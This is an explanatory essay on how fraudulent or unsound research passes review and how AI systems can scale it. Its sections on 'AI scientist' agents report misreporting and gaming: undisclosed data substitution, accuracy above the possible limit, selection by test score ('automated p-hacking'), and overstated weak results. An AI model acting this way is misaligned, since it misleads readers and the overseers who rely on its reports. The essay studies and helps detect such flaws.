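The difference is real in that sample but not much use for detecting fraud. The method classified only 57.2% of papers correctly, according to TimesLIVE's *Scientists examine fraudulent studies, discover fraud is sesquipedalian* (2015), when guessing would get 50%. If it is equally accurate for fraudulent and honest papers, a paper with a 20% chance of being fraudulent has about a 25% chance once flagged, and one with a 1% chance has a 1.3% chance. Topic can also distort such comparisons, because some subjects need more jargon than others. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* adjusts for this using each article's keywords and other details.

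Scancar and colleagues' model for finding paper-mill articles also uses only the wording, but it did far better in its tests. Paper-mill articles are probably easier to detect because mills reuse templates, which a researcher inventing data for a single paper has no need to do.

### What a checker should look for

Prestige and agreement with expectations are the best-supported explanations for why specialists accepted false work, because experiments show that both affect reviewers' judgments. False work so often survived after that because its evidence was hidden and replication was difficult. In several cases, fluent writing and a willingness to revise seem to have removed ordinary reasons for rejecting a paper. A large volume of work mattered less often. All of these features are poor warning signs, because so much sound work shares them.

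A checker needs signs that would be unlikely if the authors had done what they said. Examples include impossible arithmetic, identical noise, a modern font in a document from the 1950s, and differences between two versions of a data file that nearly all favour the hypothesis. These signs played no part in persuading anyone, and the people who accepted the work had usually not noticed them. The equivalent for a proof is a counterexample to one of its steps, such as Heawood's map.

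The features that helped false work pass can still help a checker decide where to look. If nobody else has seen the evidence, the checker can ask for it, although a refusal proves little because many honest authors don't send their data either. If a paper improved greatly after review, it makes sense to examine what the author added, as the Schön case and the procrastination study show. It also makes sense to look closely at the original records when a result would be very expensive to replicate, since other laboratories are less likely to find the mistake.

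While an experiment is still running, a checker can change something without telling the experimenter, as Wood did. Wood also proposed a fairer test for N-rays, in which one person would choose between a screen that blocked the rays and one that let them through, and another would take the photographs without knowing which screen was in place.

A false method can pass a blind test. Langmuir described the case of Fred Allison, who claimed to identify substances in extremely dilute solutions from tiny delays in flashes of light. Members of a university faculty secretly labelled 20 or 30 solutions, and Allison reportedly identified them all. The chemist Wendell Latimer announced that he had found a new form of hydrogen with the method, but he could never repeat the experiment. Chemists eventually abandoned the method, and Langmuir could not explain how either man had got his results.

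## Which of these features AI systems can reproduce at scale

The Grievance Studies hoaxers spent months learning to write for journals in fields that were not their own, and Schön invented his curves one at a time. AI systems can now do some of this work in hours and repeat it thousands of times. The evidence is strongest for invented references, selective analysis, fluent writing and volume. There is much less evidence that AI can produce the trust that Schön gained from a famous coauthor and laboratory. Most of these findings come from tests of particular models, and more capable models have usually been released since.

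### Invented references

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and several colleagues checked the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the record with the paper's citation. If the two did not match, the program searched four databases for the cited title, and the team counted the reference as fabricated only if the title appeared in none of them.

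Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, or about one in 24,000. The rate rose about fourteenfold, from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A paper with 18 fabricated references counts 18 times in these rates. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 to one in 277.

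In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist, but the fakes were convincing because they fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that other papers already cite some of the invented works. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake references.

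The audit could not establish the cause. According to Practical Neurology, the auditors suggested paper mills, deliberate misconduct, careless use of AI tools and changes in which journals the database covers. The rate began to rise sharply in mid-2024, which they think fits the spread of language models, since papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. But these models were already available in early 2023, and the rate stayed flat all that year. Researchers may have been slow to adopt them.

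About 9% of the references that the program flagged as fabricated were probably false alarms. The team did not measure how many fakes the program missed, and they excluded references without an identifier, which may well include many invented ones.

How often a system invents references depends heavily on its design. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* checked the references that five systems gave when answering questions about an operation on children. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 references (33%) and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of 33 (15%), while all 47 from OpenEvidence, a medical service, were real. The samples are small and stronger general models have since been released, but OpenEvidence's result shows that the problem is avoidable.

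Anyone can detect an invented reference by searching for its title. Sokal's hoax paper and the Grievance Studies papers cited only real works, so they would have passed this check. As AI tools get better at looking up sources, the unsound papers they produce will probably pass it too.

### Undisclosed data

Hidden flaws are more worrying. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested two "AI scientists", Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use a language model to carry out a whole research project and write the paper. The researchers made up a new problem so that the models could not have seen the answer in their training data. The systems had to find a way to predict whether a hidden rule would accept or reject a sequence of coloured shapes. A rule might require, for example, exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

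Machine learning researchers fit a method to one set of examples, the training data, and choose between versions using a second set, the validation data. They keep a third set, the test data, for a single final measurement. Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. If 20% of the labels are wrong, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80%.

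The preprint *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) lists the results of 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2. The system reported accuracy above the theoretical limit in five runs, and 100% accuracy in three. It had used only some of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The researchers found no sign that The AI Scientist v2 had trained on the test data.

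According to the logs, the system made one of these substitutions for an innocent reason, to work faster by using artificial data. But anyone reading the paper would think the system had tested its method on the real dataset. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini in these tests, and much stronger models have followed, so the rates may be different now.

### Selective analysis by AI agents

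Both systems try several approaches, and a scoring step selects which to develop and report. Luo and colleagues tested whether this step was improperly using the test results. They took sets of five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score, and vice versa. A step that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before.

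| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate about half the time. Luo and colleagues call this automated p-hacking because the system reports whatever happened to do well in the final test. This kind of p-hacking doesn't require any intention to mislead. The designers gave the scoring step access to test scores, which they could presumably remove.

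The AI Scientist v2 could choose which datasets to test its method on. When it was shown the best scores that earlier methods had supposedly achieved on each one, it chose from the easiest group 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it wasn't. But neither system seemed to favor the more flattering of two equally good measures of accuracy. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the instructions mentioned first.

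AI makes selective analysis more dangerous mainly because each extra attempt takes little effort. At a 5% significance threshold, an agent that runs 100 independent tests of nonexistent effects has a more than 99% chance of at least one false positive, compared with about 40% for a person who runs ten.

A correct answer can also hide bad reasoning. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 position paper, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In eight of them, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when conditions changed.

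### What the workflow records reveal

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, given instructions on what to look for, could detect such flaws. They collected projects with and without each of five flaws: a poor choice of datasets, training on test data, misleading measures, selection by test score, and undisclosed changes to the data. Half of the projects were sound, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

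The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of what the system had done. The logs showed which experiments the system had run but left out of the paper, and the code showed which data it had used.

No human reviewers took part, so the 53.7% does not measure how well they would do. The researchers also planted some of the flaws themselves, because the two systems rarely or never trained on test data or misused measures in the way the researchers had defined. According to the preprint, the auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models have since come out and might get more out of the logs, but they could not find information that a manuscript leaves out.

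Like the paper-mill model, the auditor would produce many false alarms if most papers were sound. If one paper in ten were flawed, and the auditor were equally accurate on flawed and sound papers, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. That is accurate enough for choosing which papers a person should examine, but not for rejecting papers automatically.

AI research could be easier to audit than Schön's in one respect, because an AI system can log every step automatically. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require these logs for research that AI systems do on their own. But people can edit logs, as the researchers did when they planted some of the flaws.

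### Fluent style and tailoring to readers

SCIgen's papers from 2005 were gibberish that a specialist could recognize within a page. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes The AI Scientist, which produces papers with real experiments, a literature search and a coherent argument. In 2025 its developers sent three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

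One success shows that a weak paper can be accepted, but not how often. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each weak paper has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Some systems now also learn what a particular audience likes. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 AI agents, run mostly on Anthropic's Sonnet model, that writes a paper from a researcher's code and results. The system downloads papers on similar topics from the last two years of the chosen conference, studies how they present their contributions, figures and results, and writes rules for its agents to follow. The Grievance Studies team learned their target journals' habits in much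 the same way, although Scientist Crew starts from real results. Nguyen and Bagci checked the generated papers for errors but did not test whether this tailoring makes acceptance more likely.

Automated reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers, as Liu, Wang and colleagues report in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

### The effect of volume

Submissions are growing very quickly in some fields. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, says that ICLR received 12,000 papers for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Many of the additional papers may be sound, and these totals do not show how many of them AI wrote.

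If most of the growth is in unsound papers, they can make up much more of the literature even when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose a field's journals receive 1,000 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, and accept 30% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound. They publish 300 sound papers and 10 unsound, so about 3% of published papers are unsound. The first two rows below show what happens when the number of unsound papers submitted rises to 2,000 and nothing else changes.

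| Unsound papers submitted | Share of them accepted | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Unsound share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 300 | 400 | 57% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 300 | 10 | 3% |

The third row assumes that overworked reviewers miss twice as many unsound papers. To keep the unsound share at 3%, as in the last row, they would have to accept only one in every 200 unsound papers, without rejecting any more of the sound ones.

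The result depends on AI increasing unsound work faster than sound work. If it multiplied both by 20, the unsound share would stay at 3%, though reviewers would have 22,000 papers to read instead of 1,100. Nobody has measured the two growth rates well. Unsound work probably grows faster, since an honest experiment still takes time and money even if AI writes it up.

### A game between authors and reviewers

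Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to explore what might happen if reviewers become less careful as their workload grows. Each author in the model chooses either exploratory research, whose reception is uncertain, or "acceptance-oriented" research, designed mainly to please reviewers. Each reviewer chooses either a careful review or a "proxy" review, which relies on superficial signs of quality such as polished presentation. Authors and reviewers gradually switch to whichever option brings them greater rewards. Acceptance-oriented work need not be false. Both humans and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

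Let *x* be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work and *y* the share of reviews that rely on proxies. The model assumes that

author's gain from acceptance-oriented work = α + β*y*

reviewer's gain from proxy review = γ + κ*x*

If β is positive, acceptance-oriented work becomes more rewarding as proxy review spreads. If κ is positive, proxy review becomes more rewarding as acceptance-oriented work spreads, for example because a growing number of papers makes it harder to read each one carefully. When both are positive, each practice encourages the other.

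Liu and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author.

| Kind of research | Cost to the author | Chance of acceptance, careful review | Chance of acceptance, proxy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.1 | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 65% | 45% |

If every review is careful, the average payoff is 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 for exploratory work and 0.35 for acceptance-oriented work. If every review relies on proxies, the payoff for exploratory work falls to 0.25 and the payoff for acceptance-oriented work rises to 0.55. When a share *y* of reviews rely on proxies, an author's gain from choosing acceptance-oriented work is −0.1 + 0.4*y*, which is positive if *y* is more than a quarter. When a share *x* of authors do acceptance-oriented work, a reviewer's gain from relying on proxies is −0.2 + 0.4*x*, which is positive if *x* is more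 than half.

In the model, a field settles into one of two stable states, depending on where it starts and how quickly each group adapts. Either everyone does exploratory work and careful reviews, or everyone does acceptance-oriented work and proxy reviews. The acceptance rate is 65% in both, so the number of publications can't be used to tell them apart. If an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the average value per submission is 0.39 in the second state, compared with 0.65 in the first. If it has 1.2 times the value, the average in the second state is 0.78. Whether the second state is harmful therefore depends on an assumption about the papers' value, which can't be checked using the model.

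A change in productivity can eliminate the better state. If authors can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time an exploratory one takes, they earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, more than the 0.45 they would earn from the exploratory paper. This is the most direct reason in the model to worry about AI, because it holds even when every review is careful.

One remedy is for an institution to pay for independent, careful reviews of a random share of papers. With the original numbers, it would have to cover more than 75% of them to be sure of rescuing a field where every other review relies on proxies. Another remedy is to reward careful reviewers, and a temporary reward can be enough if it lasts until careful reviewing and exploratory work support each other.

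The main version of the model does not limit how many papers a conference can accept, and it assumes that people copy whatever has worked best. Its two states also depend on κ being positive. When Liu and colleagues removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers, the field returned to careful reviewing from both starting points they tried. They present the model as a warning about a possible mechanism, not as a forecast, and nobody has measured β or κ at a real conference.

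### What is harder to produce

Text is easier to fake than people and objects. Helen Wilson, the invented researcher in the Grievance Studies hoax, had an accepted paper and an institute with a website, but the deception failed once a reporter looked for her colleagues. An AI system could write a more convincing website, but it could not easily supply teachers and coworkers who remembered her. It also cannot give a visiting scientist a working transistor or provide a witness who watched someone measure it.

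This protection has limits. Schön had no working devices to show and no witnesses to his main results, yet he kept his reputation for two years. A professor who signs an AI-written paper gives it the prestige it would otherwise lack. In mathematics and much of machine learning, there may be no physical object to ask for, and current AI scientist systems mostly work in computer science.

In one test, AI agents failed to produce research that satisfied experts. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

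The agents did all the programming without help. But they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Although the papers used correct grammar and technical vocabulary, the reviewers found the writing dense and unclear, and scored it 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity.

The agents were also poor at revising. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Schön had answered his referees much more persuasively by inventing the data they asked for.

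This study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. When the team repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

The rejections do not show that ordinary reviewers would have stopped these papers, since few reviewers have spent months on the same question. The agents were also trying to do good research. Someone trying to deceive reviewers could tell an agent to invent a larger dataset with a clearer result.

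### AI as a checker

AI can also help find false work. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. According to Retraction Watch, the Columbia team used AI to separate invented references from real ones with abbreviated titles, in a collection too large to check by hand. Journals already use Scancar and colleagues' model to help pick out possible paper-mill submissions. AI systems can write formal versions of proofs for a checker such as Lean. STOC offered its 2026 authors a tool based on Google's Gemini that looked for technical mistakes before they submitted.

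Scientist Crew writes papers and checks them. It recalculates every number from the raw results, fetches each reference from a database, and compares each claim with a list of what the data support. These checks stopped 85 problems in its developers' own runs, though some were minor, such as a table too wide for its column. The system also caught every reference the developers had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper.

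Two people then examined five finished papers by hand, two from Scientist Crew and three from a single AI agent. The numbers were almost always right. The main remaining error was overgeneralization, such as a claim about a whole class of methods when the study had tested only one. Nguyen and Bagci added a list of what each study had not tested, and the system then caught four of the five exaggerated sentences, up from three.

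These checks compare the paper with something else, such as a database, the raw results or the rules of logic. Automated checks are less reliable when they have only the paper, as Luo and colleagues' audit found and SCORE's first machine forecasts had suggested. Even a perfect recalculation would not have exposed Stapel, because his invented scores were in the data file.

### STOC's new rules

The organizers of STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, say that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. They expect more submissions, more mediocre papers and more speakers who can't answer basic questions. The 2027 *Call for Papers* allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but authors must disclose substantial use. All listed authors must be human and are responsible for the work. Each author can put their name on at most five submissions, which are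 public and no longer anonymous.

Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which one of the authors explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and prohibit AI-generated presentations. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

STOC lists 1,665 submissions despite the limit of five, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, though there might have been more without the limit. If three members of the 99-person programme committee read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with about 24 before. Outside reviewers will take on some of this work.

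The video tests whether an author understands the paper, not whether the paper is right. Someone with a correct AI-written proof could fail, while a fabricator like Stapel, who designed his own studies, could give an excellent talk. Publishing the authors' names makes them answerable for their work and makes it harder to submit under an invented identity. But it also lets reputation influence reviewers again, as it did in the experiment with the Nobel laureate's finance paper. The organizers call the rules experiments and will tell authors their decisions on 1 February 2027.
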